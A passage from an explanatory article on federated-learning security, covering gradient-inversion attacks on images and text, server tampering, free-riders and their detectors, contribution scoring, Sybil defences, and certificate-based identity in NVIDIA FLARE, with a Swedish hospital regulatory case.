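| Swin-T, SwinV2-T | Adapted to CIFAR-10, one image | Accurate images |
| ResNet-18, normalising before each convolution | CIFAR-10, 16 images | Recognisable content |
| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | CIFAR-10, 16 images | Nothing meaningful |
| YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet, DETR (detectors) | One photograph | Noise or weak colour |

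For the three detectors, $\nu$ was between 0.88 and 0.97. YOLOv8-nano became vulnerable only when the client normalised with stored averages instead of computing them from its own batch, which is not the usual way to train it. Its $\nu$ then fell from 0.97 to 0.00, and the attack recovered a faint but visible picture. However, a low $\nu$ does not guarantee that the attack will succeed. The versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T adapted to CIFAR-10 had $\nu$ values of 0.09 and 0.01, yet both resisted the full attack. When the attack started from a copy of the real image with noise mixed in, the final quality depended on how good the copy was, and the gradient seemed to add little.

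Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction by an honest-but-curious server is unlikely for modern image classifiers and detectors, even with one image per batch. Their evidence is good for the configurations they tested but limited in places. They used a single target image in each setting, and at ImageNet resolution the probe gave a rate of zero for every model, including those that resisted reconstruction. Most of the team also works for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software.

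The conclusion doesn't cover malicious servers, data other than images, or attackers with a learned prior, meaning a model of what the client's data probably look like. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier attack using a learned prior reconstructed 224 × 224 images from a vision transformer. The company running the hospitals' server could build such a prior from public collections of chest X-rays. Valadi and colleagues also warn that medical imaging often uses small networks, low resolution and normalisation before each convolution, all of which resemble the vulnerable cases. The ten hospitals therefore can't rely on the general finding without testing their own classifier.

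### Recovering text

Gradient matching is awkward to apply to text because language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker can't change one token gradually into another the way they can adjust a pixel's brightness. But the limited number of possible tokens also helps the attacker by narrowing the search.

Recent attacks exploit the mixtures described above. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the weight gradient of a linear layer consists of mixtures of those lists. Suppose each list has 2,000 numbers and the batch contains 300 tokens. The mixtures then occupy at most 300 of the 2,000 possible dimensions. The list for a token in the batch lies within this space, while the list for any other token almost certainly does not. The DAGER attack checks candidate tokens this way, but a little noise in the gradient makes its pass-or-fail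 test unreliable. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts a guess gradually to reduce its distance from the space.

The tests of TIGER assumed an honest-but-curious server and used Wikipedia passages on two of Google's Gemma models. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, TIGER did slightly better than DAGER without noise. With noise of standard deviation up to 0.001, DAGER recovered almost nothing, while TIGER still scored above 70% on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words two texts share. On EmbeddingGemma, which reads whole passages at once, TIGER scored 60% with up to 16 passages in a batch. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so 70% may fall well short of a readable copy, but names and diagnoses can be sensitive even out of order.

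Kalikman and colleagues call these the first successful reconstructions against differential privacy. However, the noise level alone doesn't determine how strong that privacy was, because $\varepsilon$ also depends on the cap on each contribution.

Many federations freeze the language model and train only small added components called adapters, so clients share far fewer numbers. In January 2026, *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* noted that most earlier attacks assumed full retraining and that the risk with adapters was underexplored. By August 2026, *MineGrad* reported perfect or nearly perfect recovery of text from the gradients of LoRA, a popular type of adapter, in a test with 100 users training a text classifier. The attack did better with larger adapters and worse with longer texts, but it still worked with very small adapters. Guo and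 colleagues found that attacks on adapters succeeded on low-resolution images but failed on ImageNet.

Larger batches may not protect text for long either. *SOMP* (2026) describes an attack on gradients that combine several texts, and it improves most on earlier methods when the texts are long and the batches are larger. All these results come from papers that introduce new attacks, so they are better evidence of what is possible in favourable settings than of the average risk. Even so, a federation that trains on doctors' notes has much less reason to be confident that its data will stay private than one that trains a modern classifier on high-resolution photographs.

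### A server that alters the model

The operator of a malicious server can send clients parameters chosen to make their updates leak more.

Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, do this by controlling which examples activate a neuron. The two examples above, (0.2, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.4), add up to 0.7 and 1.1. If the operator sets the neuron's weights to (1, 1) and its bias to −0.9, only the second example activates it. Suppose the operator has also set the later layers so that every active example has a $\delta$ of 1. The attack then takes two rounds:

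1. With a bias of −0.9, the client returns average gradients of (0.35, 0.20) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Dividing gives (0.7, 0.4), the second example.
2. With a bias of 0.1, both examples activate the neuron, and the client returns (0.45, 0.45) and 1.0. Subtracting the first round's gradients leaves (0.10, 0.25) and 0.5. Dividing gives (0.2, 0.5), the first example.

Changing the bias moves a flat boundary, or hyperplane, through the data, and the attacker looks for positions that each let in one more example. The attacker doesn't know these positions in advance, so the attack tries many candidates at once with different neurons, discards the intervals between them where the gradient did not change, and searches the rest more finely. The number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the batch size.

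With a layer of 1,000 neurons, the attacker recovered 32% of a batch of 4,096 records from a table of phone-sensor readings, each with 561 values, after 5 rounds, 71% after 10 and 99.98% after 50. An earlier attack recovered about 2% in 50 rounds. Medical and financial records are often tables too, so the risk extends beyond images. But the test required each client to compute one gradient over its whole dataset every round. Diana and colleagues leave open how to attack clients that take many steps on small batches, as the ten hospitals do.

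Secure aggregation does not necessarily stop this. Diana and colleagues argue that the sum of the updates acts like the gradient of one larger batch, so their attack could still recover the records, though without showing which client each came from. Other attacks single out one client. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the operator can design the model so that every client except the victim sends zero at certain positions. If three clients send 0, 0 and 0.16 at one position, the sum is 0.16, so the operator learns the victim's value despite the masks.

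Clients could check that they all received the same model by comparing their copies, but this fails if the operator sends everyone the same altered model, as happens in some attacks. Suimon and colleagues propose changing secure aggregation so that the server obtains the sum at a position in the update only if enough clients sent a non-zero value there.

Clients can also inspect the model itself, and Guo and colleagues consider attacks by malicious servers impractical for this reason. Many of these attacks leave obvious traces, such as rows of identical weights. Dabholkar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MAUI*, measured how varied the weights in each part of a network were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary layers scored above 0.99 and tampered ones below 0.5. They then designed an attack that passes this check. It applies when the server supplies a pretrained model and clients train only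 the last few layers:

1. Before the federation starts, the operator trains the main part of the model so that images that look different also have clearly different internal representations.
2. The operator trains the last layers so that each neuron responds to as few examples in a batch as possible. The weights come from training, so they look normal.
3. When a client sends its gradient, the operator uses the division described above to extract the representations of individual images.
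4. For each representation, the operator searches for an image that would produce it.

The operator could extract about 80% of the representations from batches of 8 images, and between 26% and 37% from batches of 512. On ImageNet, the reconstructions scored between 17 and 25 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, compared with 9 to 12 for the next-best method. Each increase of 10 decibels means one-tenth the squared error. Models prepared on CIFAR-10's images of everyday objects also gave accurate reconstructions of small retina scans, so the operator may not need medical images to attack a hospital.

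Although the attack passed one detector, a client that tested the pretrained model might still be suspicious of its low accuracy. The special training lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet to 61%, while ordinary training gives about 76%.

Noise can stop the attack if the clients add it themselves. In one set of tests, MAUI still recovered a quarter to a half of a batch of eight at an $\varepsilon$ of 1,000, but failed at 10. Dabholkar and colleagues also warn that strong noise makes the gradients too inaccurate for useful training. Ren and Zhang (2026) explain why mathematically in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*. With a fixed step size and constant noise, their guarantee leaves a gap between the model's final error and the lowest possible error, however long training lasts. They suggest adding noise only at right angles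 to the gradient, so that each step still moves in the right direction, and report a better balance of privacy and accuracy on data that included chest X-rays.

### A client that spies on the others

A malicious client can work from the global models it receives. If $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ are two successive models and $\eta$ is the step size, it can compute

$$g = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}}{\eta}$$

The change in the global model from one round to the next is roughly the average gradient of all the clients, and an attacker can try gradient matching on it. Encrypting the updates doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only needs the global models that every client receives. The more clients there are, the harder it should be to separate their data.

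Yue and colleagues studied a client that also poisons the model to make private data easier to reconstruct. A half-trained model tends to leak more than a well-trained one, so the attacker benefits from slowing training. They tested the attack with ten clients on MNIST's handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. Each client took five steps per round on batches of 100. Of the poisons tested, sending the gradient with its sign reversed generally gave the lowest reconstruction error. It also reduced the model's final accuracy on digits from 81.4% to 48.1%.

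Some defences made the leak worse. Robust aggregation may average updates from fewer clients or slow training. Noise that clients added for differential privacy also slowed training, and in the first 20 rounds it led to better reconstructions than no defence. According to the abstract, a badly chosen defence improved the reconstructed images by 10% to 15%.

These were small greyscale images, and operators would probably investigate a model that got half its digits wrong. A client can also run the attack without poisoning anything. The reconstructions are then usually worse, but nothing in its updates shows that it is spying. In a small federation, the client also has fewer updates to separate.

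### The Swedish hospital pilot

Two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, had the smallest possible federation. They wanted to jointly train a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In autumn 2022, Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, advised them on the law as part of a trial in which it guided one project in depth. The partners used no real personal data during the project, according to IMY's presentation slides, *Decentraliserad AI inom hälso- och sjukvården* (2023).

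In its final report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), IMY concluded that sharing model parameters between the two healthcare providers amounted to disclosing patient data. It considered it possible, "albeit cumbersome", for either provider to obtain personal data from the other through membership inference or model inversion. Swedish law generally makes patient data secret, and IMY did not assess whether any exception would allow the disclosure. It also said that its conclusion need not apply to other forms of federated learning.

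Valadi and colleagues report that the project was not extended as a result, and they cite this as a reason to study when attacks actually work. IMY had not banned the project. It relied on the possibility of an attack, and its published summary does not estimate how likely one was to succeed.

The feasibility study would not have settled the matter. It covers images, but the Swedish model used tables of patient records. It also assumes that the server is the attacker, whereas IMY was worried about the other hospital. Nor does it test membership inference, which would have been serious here because everyone in the data had heart failure. Valadi and colleagues add that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning. A 2026 government inquiry treats it and similar techniques as ways to share data responsibly, provided the particular risks are properly assessed.

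## How does a free-rider get the model without contributing?

A free-rider can get the global model without doing any real training, just by uploading numbers in the right format each round and downloading the next model.

*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) gives two main motives for free-riding. A client may have no suitable data, or none it is willing to expose, or it may want to save computing power. Either way, it hopes to be paid for taking part or to get a model it could not have trained alone. Joining may also be the only way to get the model's parameters, because the owners of a valuable model would usually sell access through an online service and keep the parameters to themselves (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2021, *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*).

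Competitors may also want to avoid helping their rivals. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) cites MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project in which rival pharmaceutical companies trained models together.

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish anonymous free-riders, who lack the data or computers to train, from selfish ones, who have both but hold them back. A selfish free-rider may also start out honest. Nakamura (2026) suggests in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* that an organisation could stop training partway through but keep collecting the model because of a change in budget, priorities or competition. Contracts may forbid this, but they don't detect it. The evidence so far concerns incentives more than actual cases, so it is hard to say how common free-riding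 is.

Unlike a poisoner, who wants to change the model, a free-rider wants it to be as good as possible. The harm falls mainly on the other members, who do all the work and lose exclusive use of the result. If two of the ten hospitals free-ride, the classifier is also trained without their patients' data. A free-rider still receives every global model, which is all a client needs to try to reconstruct the others' data.

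### Three ways to fake an update

The simplest strategy, which Fraboni and colleagues call plain free-riding, is to return the global model unchanged. The server can detect this by checking whether the client's update is exactly zero, unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

To avoid this check, the free-rider can add random noise. It tries to match the size of the randomness in honest updates, which arises because each client trains on randomly chosen batches. In Fraboni and colleagues' tests, the free-rider measured how much the global model changed in the first round, generated noise with the same spread, and reduced the noise in later rounds.

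A third strategy is to resubmit the last change in the global model. If $w_{t-1}$ and $w_t$ are the two most recent global models, the free-rider sends $w_t - w_{t-1}$. Lin and colleagues call this the delta weights attack. The fake update is built from real ones, so it points in a plausible direction. Several free-riders who do this will send identical updates, so each may also add a little noise.

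These strategies affect the average differently. Suppose that ten clients have equal weight and two return no change. If $\bar u$ is the average update of the eight honest clients, the server computes

$$\frac{8\bar u + 2 \times 0}{10} = 0.8\,\bar u$$

Each step is 0.8 times as long as it would be with only the honest clients. Suppose a model has one parameter that starts at 4, and each round of honest training moves it halfway to the right answer, 8.

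| Round | Eight honest clients alone | Two more return no change | Two more resubmit the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| 2 | 7.00 | 6.56 | 6.88 |
| 3 | 7.50 | 7.14 | 7.58 |
| 4 | 7.75 | 7.48 | 7.89 |

In the last column, the free-riders return the model unchanged in round 1 because they have no earlier change to copy. After that, their copying makes up for the lost speed, and training even overtakes the honest run. Repeating part of the previous step is a standard way to speed up training, known as momentum, and it works well here because every step points the same way. The free-riders still add no information, since the server could have repeated the step itself.

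With federated averaging, the slowdown depends on how many examples a free-rider claims to have. If the smallest hospital, with a weight of 0.02, returned no change, it would shorten each step by 2%, while the largest would shorten it by 30%. A free-rider that wants the model quickly therefore has reason to claim little data, unless it is paid by the amount it claims. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists a related trick in which a client trains on a small dataset but claims it is large to earn more.

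Robust aggregation can make a plain free-rider more harmful. Suppose two honest updates are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distance between them is 2, but the squared distance from each to an empty update of (0, 0) is only 1. Krum adopts the update closest to its neighbours, so it may pick the free-rider's when honest updates are widely scattered, which would leave the global model unchanged in that round.

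### Why training can still converge

Fraboni and colleagues proved that training with free-riders can end at the same model that the honest clients would have produced alone. Write $H(w)$ for the average of the honest clients' local models when they start from $w$, and $p$ for the free-riders' share of the weight. If the free-riders return the model unchanged, then

$$w_{t+1} = (1-p)\,H(w_t) + p\,w_t$$

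Training comes to rest when $w_{t+1} = w_t$. The $p\,w_t$ then cancels, which leaves $w = H(w)$, the same resting point as without free-riders.

Proving that training still converges when free-riders take part requires further assumptions. At least one client must be honest, and training must converge without the free-riders. The proof also assumes that each client's error is a quadratic function with its minimum at that client's best parameter value, and that the randomness in its training is Gaussian. Neural networks satisfy these last two assumptions only approximately.

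The result holds on average, but individual runs vary. A free-rider's noise and a larger claimed dataset both increase that variation. In the example above, if the two free-riders add independent noise with standard deviation $\varphi$ in every round, the final model keeps fluctuating with an extra standard deviation of about 0.18$\varphi$. If their noise and the honest clients' randomness both fade to zero, the difference disappears. A free-rider who wants a good model therefore has a reason to reduce the noise over time, which also makes the free-rider look more like an honest client.

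The experiments combined five honest clients with one, five or 45 free-riders (about 15%, 50% and 90% of the total). The tasks included recognising digits and small photographs and predicting the next character in Shakespeare. On Shakespeare, final accuracy stayed within the range seen in 30 runs with only honest clients, even with 90% free-riders. Training was slightly slower with 50% free-riders and extremely slow with 90%, where the error was still falling when the run ended. Accuracy probably looked normal because this model reaches its best accuracy early. The delay could matter more than the theorem suggests for a federation that trains to a fixed deadline.

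### Early detectors

Lin and colleagues also built the first detectors. They trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits with 100 clients, usually including one free-rider, and looked for fake updates in rounds 5 and 80.

They first tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, expecting it to reconstruct fake updates badly. But when the free-rider sent small random numbers, its update had the lowest reconstruction error, perhaps because the numbers varied so little. A more elaborate detector, DAGMM, combines the compressed update with measures of the reconstruction error and estimates how unusual the combination is. It detected the random numbers but missed some resubmitted changes.

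Lin and colleagues' own method, STD-DAGMM, also uses the standard deviation of the numbers in the update. It separated a single free-rider from the 99 honest clients even when the free-rider resubmitted the last change with well-chosen noise. With 20 free-riders, no threshold separated the two groups completely. They assumed that a free-rider never trains, and they warned that secure aggregation could make detection difficult.

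### Honest clients that look like free-riders

An honest client can even send an update of exactly zero. In the three-client example used to explain federated averaging, the first round brings the model to 6, which is the mean of client B's data. In the second round, B trains correctly but returns the model unchanged because its gradient is zero. If the server's operator expelled B as a free-rider, the federation would lose 30% of its examples and the model would approach 8.86 instead of the correct 8.

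Honest updates also tend to shrink as the model improves. In the table above, the honest step falls from 2 in the first round to 0.25 in the fourth, so a small update late in training is weak evidence of free-riding. Testing the model with and without the suspicious update may not help either, because each round changes the model very little after the early stages, as Lin and colleagues note. But they found free-riders easier to detect near the end of training, so the pattern of numbers within an update can still help identify a free-rider even when the update's size is uninformative.

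A detector that looks for outliers could flag the specialist lung centre because its data are unusual. A free-rider who resubmits the last global update may look more normal, since that update is close to the average.

### Detecting clients that stop training

Nakamura's 2026 detector, S2-WEF, is designed to catch clients that begin honestly and start free-riding later. It builds on WEF-defense, in which each client reports how often each weight in one layer changed by more than the average during local training. After five training steps, an honest client might report counts of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for four weights. A free-rider that made up only the final model has no intermediate steps to count, so it would report something like 5, 5, 0 and 0.

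WEF-defense adds up these counts over all rounds, so a client's honest start can hide its later free-riding. Nakamura also devised an attack that produces more realistic counts. The free-rider divides the last change to the global model into as many parts as there are training steps and adds a little noise to each.

S2-WEF treats every round separately:

1. The server uses its own past global models to calculate the counts that a free-rider would report if it resubmitted the last change.
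2. It scores each client on how closely its counts match this forgery, and on how far they differ from the other clients' counts.
3. It divides the clients into two groups if their scores are clearly separated, and treats the group further from the typical client as suspicious.
4. It excludes that group for the round if at least half its members exceed the threshold on either score.

In the main tests, one client in ten stopped training from the third round on. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that were correct with the share of free-riding that the detector caught. A perfect detector scores 1. The free-rider in these runs resubmitted the last global change, and WEF-defense used only the current round's counts.

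| Data | STD-DAGMM | WEF-defense | S2-WEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Adult (a table of incomes), IID | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

S2-WEF averaged at least 0.90 in all but one of 40 combinations of data and attack. The comparison somewhat disadvantages STD-DAGMM, which must first learn from honest updates, because Nakamura redistributed the clients' data between that stage and the test. Real clients' data also change, though perhaps less abruptly.

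The F1 scores understate the problem of false accusations. When there were no free-riders, S2-WEF flagged 8.8% of honest submissions on Adult and 9.7% on CIFAR-10. In a federation of ten clients, that is almost one honest client per round. Excluding the flagged submissions barely changed the model's accuracy, but a hospital would probably object to being wrongly accused of cheating. The lowest F1 score, 0.86 on non-IID Adult data, was mostly due to one run in which an honest client's counts resembled the simulated forgery.

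The method also depends on counts that the clients report themselves. Nakamura acknowledges that a client could learn what honest counts look like while it is still training and forge them later. S2-WEF excludes a free-rider's update, but the free-rider still receives the next global model, so the federation would need a separate rule to remove the incentive to free-ride.

### Scoring what each client adds

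Contribution scoring measures how much each client improves the model, usually on a shared test set. Payments or access to the model can then depend on the score, so nobody has to decide whether a particular client cheated.

Client $i$'s leave-one-out score is the model's performance with every client minus its performance without client $i$. It undervalues clients with similar data. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points whether one or both of two hospitals take part. Removing only one doesn't change accuracy, so each hospital scores zero, as a free-rider would.

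The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by considering every possible group of the other clients. If $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained by group $S$, and there are $K$ clients, client $i$ scores

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{K-1}{|S|}}$$

The two hospitals now get 5 points each, and a client that adds nothing to any group gets zero. But ten clients can form 1,024 groups, so in practice federations would have to approximate the score. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) warns that randomness in the training and the approximation makes such scores uncertain.

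Pejo and colleagues found that the approximations can be very unreliable. They gave five clients CIFAR-10 images and randomized a growing share of the labels, from none for the first client to all for the fifth. Under plain averaging, an approximate Shapley method gave the first client almost the same share of the total score (0.203) as the fifth (0.189). A simpler score, based on how well each update aligned with the global one, ranked these two clients correctly under plain averaging. When the server used Krum, the simpler score put the fifth client ahead, 0.212 to 0.188.

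Clients can also manipulate the scores. In one test on IID data, an attacker roughly doubled its approximate Shapley score for a round by designing its update to maximise that score. The attacker needed the server's entire test set and the other clients' updates, which a free-rider would not normally have.

Some newer methods need no test data. In *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026) measure how evenly a client's update to the last layer spreads across the classes. They argue that scores based only on similarity to the average can penalise useful but unusual clients. Their method has a similar weakness, because a client whose data cover few classes will get a low score. Random noise can score well because it spreads quite evenly. They also propose a version that checks whether the update agrees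 with the global one, which should help against noise. It would probably help less against a free-rider who resubmits the last global change, since that change covers many classes and often points in the right direction.

Secure aggregation makes scoring even harder, because only client $i$ knows its own update and can calculate the model without it. Leave-one-out then depends on clients reporting their own scores honestly. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) proposes Everybody-Else, a score that uses only the other clients' reports. With nine clients, its rankings had correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 with an approximate Shapley ranking across four image datasets, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out.

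A method that ranks clients well can still reward a free-rider. In an example from Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, client A adds nothing to any group, B always adds 1 and C always adds 2. The Shapley values are 0, 1 and 2, but Everybody-Else gives 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so A collects a quarter of the reward. The researchers consider this a minor drawback compared with the benefit of preventing clients from inflating their own scores, partly because real free-riders can send noise instead of an obvious zero. But noise adds nothing useful to the model either, so a free-rider who sends it could still be rewarded.

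## How are clients given identities, and what does that prevent?

Most defences against poisoning limit each client separately. If each update's norm is limited to 5, an attacker who registers 900 clients alongside 100 honest ones can shift the average update by up to 4.5 per round, compared with about 0.05 for an attacker with one client.

In a Sybil attack, one attacker takes part under many false identities. A free-rider can use them to collect several rewards, and the operator of a malicious server can use fake clients to isolate one real update under secure aggregation. Identity checks are meant to make each extra client difficult or impossible to create.

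### Fake clients cost almost nothing

Shejwalkar and colleagues based their low estimates of how many clients are malicious on the cost of breaking into real phones. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) pointed out that an attacker can run fake phones instead. Android emulators are free, one computer can run many of them, and the attacker has no anti-malware software to evade.

A fake client has no real training data and knows only the global models that the server sends it, but MPAF needs nothing else. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for example one with random parameters. In every round, each fake client sends

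$$g = \lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ is a large number, one million by default. If the fake clients sent random noise, it would push the model in a different direction each round and much of the effect would cancel. MPAF always pulls towards the same useless model.

Cao and Gong added fake clients to a system with 1,000 genuine ones. Ten fake clients were enough to reduce a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. On a dataset of shopping records, accuracy with trimmed mean fell by 32% with 100 fake clients and by 49% with 250, even though the server knew exactly how many there were. On small pictures of clothing, trimmed mean combined with a norm limit reached at most 68% accuracy under attack, compared with 85% without an attack or a limit.

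The fake clients in these tests were already inside the federation, so the results show what happens if identity checks fail, but not how easily an attacker could get 100 emulators into a real service. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues mention that some frameworks limit how many new clients can join per round. That slows mass registration, but a patient attacker can spread the registrations over many rounds.

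### Looking for clients that act alike

A server that cannot tell who is behind each client can still look for clients that behave too similarly. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) proposed a defence of this kind, called FoolsGold, in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*. They first showed how few Sybils, or fake clients controlled by one attacker, an attack may need. Each of ten honest clients held images of a different digit, and the attacker's clients held 1s labelled as 7s. With one malicious client, the final model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, the figure rose to 96.2%, because they outnumbered the only client with correctly labelled 1s. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

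FoolsGold works as follows:

1. The server adds up each client's updates from all rounds so far.
2. It compares the totals in pairs, using the cosine of the angle between them. It then lowers the similarity scores of clients that seem to resemble a Sybil only by chance.
3. It gives each client a weight of 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client.
4. It rescales the weights so that the highest is 1, and then pushes the others towards 0 or 1.

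Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, while no honest client has a similarity above 0.2 to any other client. The Sybils start with weights of 0.02 and the honest clients with weights of at least 0.8. After the last step, the Sybils' weights are 0 and the honest clients' weights are 1.

FoolsGold stopped the digit attack even with 990 Sybils and only ten honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, because it detects attackers by how similar their updates are to each other. The server must also see every client's updates and link them from round to round, which rules out secure aggregation. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, a 2023 paper that builds on FoolsGold, adds that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients.

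An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can make its Sybils' updates look different from each other. Fung and colleagues describe a simple trick in which one Sybil adds random noise to its update and another subtracts the same noise. The two updates no longer look alike, but their sum is unchanged.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tested a related attack in which each Sybil adds its own noise. When five Sybils joined ten honest hospitals, the hospitals' updates resembled one another more than the Sybils' updates did, so FoolsGold suppressed the hospitals. The Sybils had about a third of the total weight in round 10 and all of it by round 26.

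*FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats aggregation as a linear algebra problem. Its method kept the success rate of targeted attacks low when 20% to 80% of clients were malicious, but the model stayed accurate only when up to 50% were malicious.

### Checking who may join

In a federation of hospitals, the organisers can check who the members are before training starts. Tertulino and colleagues compared this approach with defences that examine the hospitals' model updates. They trained a model to predict which patients die in hospital, using 546,028 admissions from one hospital system, divided unevenly among ten simulated hospitals. In the version with identity checks, an authority such as a licensing board verifies each hospital and signs a credential for it, and the server ignores updates from anyone without a valid credential.

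In the runs below, each Sybil trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. The figures are AUCs, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Defence | 5 Sybils, 10 hospitals | 10 Sybils, 10 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Norm bounding | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Median of each parameter | 0.883 | 0.186 |
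| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity check, then plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

Krum and the median withstood five Sybils, but when half the clients were Sybils, the model ranked patients worse than guessing. FoolsGold did well because these Sybils shared a goal and did not disguise it. The identity check worked equally well with either number of Sybils, since none of their updates reached the average. As Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge, this result follows from the design. The experiment mainly confirms that their software enforces the identity rule, as it rejected all 15,785 submissions that Sybils attempted during training.

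One design keeps the list of approved hospitals on a blockchain, where each hospital also records a hash of its update every round. This lets any member check whose updates the server was supposed to use. Using the blockchain costs about $28 per round for ten hospitals on the main Ethereum network, at the paper's assumed prices, and about $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it. According to the paper, ordinary certificates would exclude Sybils just as well at negligible cost if the members trust one operator to check them.

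### Startup kits in NVIDIA FLARE

FLARE is an open-source framework for federated learning that NVIDIA maintains. It uses ordinary certificates. A certificate is a signed file that links a name to a public key, and its owner keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to prove that the name is theirs. Version 2.7 issues identities as follows:

1. A project administrator runs a provisioning tool, which creates a root certificate authority. This is the key that signs every other certificate in the federation.
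2. The tool creates a startup kit for each hospital, for the server and for each user. A kit contains the root certificate, the participant's own certificate and its private key. The root authority signs the kit so that the recipient can detect tampering.
3. The administrator sends each kit to the person responsible for that site.
4. When a hospital starts its client, the client and server connect over mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and in its mutual form both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys.
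5. The client logs in, and the server issues a token with a signature that ties it to the client's name. Every later message carries the name, token and signature, and the server checks them before it processes the message.

The private keys are 2,048 bits long, and the certificates expire after 360 days.

The signature in step 5 covers the link between the token and the name, but not the model update. Someone who copies a token and its signature may therefore be able to send messages in the hospital's name. NVIDIA's *Communication Security* tells sites never to share either one. Version 2.8.0 also ties tokens to their origin, according to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0*.

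Sending out the kits is another weak point. An older NVIDIA guide, *Identity Security*, notes that the process depends on trusting the people involved and recommends sending each kit and its password separately. The administrator's tool also creates every private key, so a dishonest administrator could keep copies and impersonate any hospital.

NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* describes an alternative offered in version 2.8.0. Each hospital creates its own private key and sends the administrator only a certificate request, which the administrator signs and returns with the root certificate. The hospital can then check the root certificate's hash through a separate channel, such as a phone call. If it skips this optional check, someone who intercepts the exchange could substitute a different root certificate and later pose as the server.

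The new workflow's default settings are looser. Certificates last 1,095 days, according to NVIDIA's *Cert Command*, and connections use one-way TLS, in which only the server presents a certificate. The client proves its identity when it logs in.

### Stolen kits, dishonest members and careless issuers

A thief who copies a hospital's startup kit and can unlock it can pose as that hospital. The usual remedy is to revoke the hospital's certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. Nevis' *Certificate validation*, a guide to the company's login software, describes how the issuer can do this by publishing a list of revoked certificates or by answering queries about individual ones.

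FLARE's new certificate command can create a root authority, request a certificate and approve a request, but it can't revoke a certificate. FLARE supports custom checks when clients register, so a federation could write a plug-in that rejects the stolen identity. It could also create a new root authority and reissue every kit. If nobody notices the theft, the thief can use the kit until the certificate expires, which could be almost a year away under the older default and almost three years under the new one.

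Credentials on Tertulino and colleagues' blockchain are public, so anyone could try to restore a revoked hospital's access by resubmitting its old credential. To prevent this, their software accepts a credential only if the authority issued it after the most recent revocation. But revocation doesn't undo earlier damage, because the thief's previous updates have already shaped the global model.

A valid certificate also does not stop the hospital that holds it from poisoning the model. When the largest of the ten simulated hospitals reversed its own labels, the identity check with plain averaging gave a mean AUC of 0.746. When the two largest did so, the mean fell to 0.411, although results varied widely between the three runs. Using the median instead of plain averaging brought it back up to 0.893, because two dishonest hospitals out of ten are a minority. Tertulino and colleagues therefore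 recommend combining identity checks, which keep Sybils from becoming the majority, with robust aggregation such as the median, which limits the harm that a minority of real members can do.

A certificate also does not prove how much data a member hospital has, so the hospital can still increase its weight in federated averaging by overstating its number of examples.

The protection also depends on whoever issues the identities, because a careless or corrupt issuer can certify hospitals that don't exist. Letting hospitals create their own private keys doesn't prevent this, since the root authority can still sign a certificate for any name. If the technology company that runs the hospitals' server also held the root key, it could certify enough fake clients to isolate a real hospital's update. The hospitals would be safer if they checked one another's certificates instead of relying on the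 server to do so, and if a health ministry or the consortium held the root key.

### A billion phones

Nobody can vet a billion phone owners by hand, but the makers of phone operating systems can automatically confirm that a request comes from a genuine app on a genuine device. This is called app attestation, and the main services are Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity.

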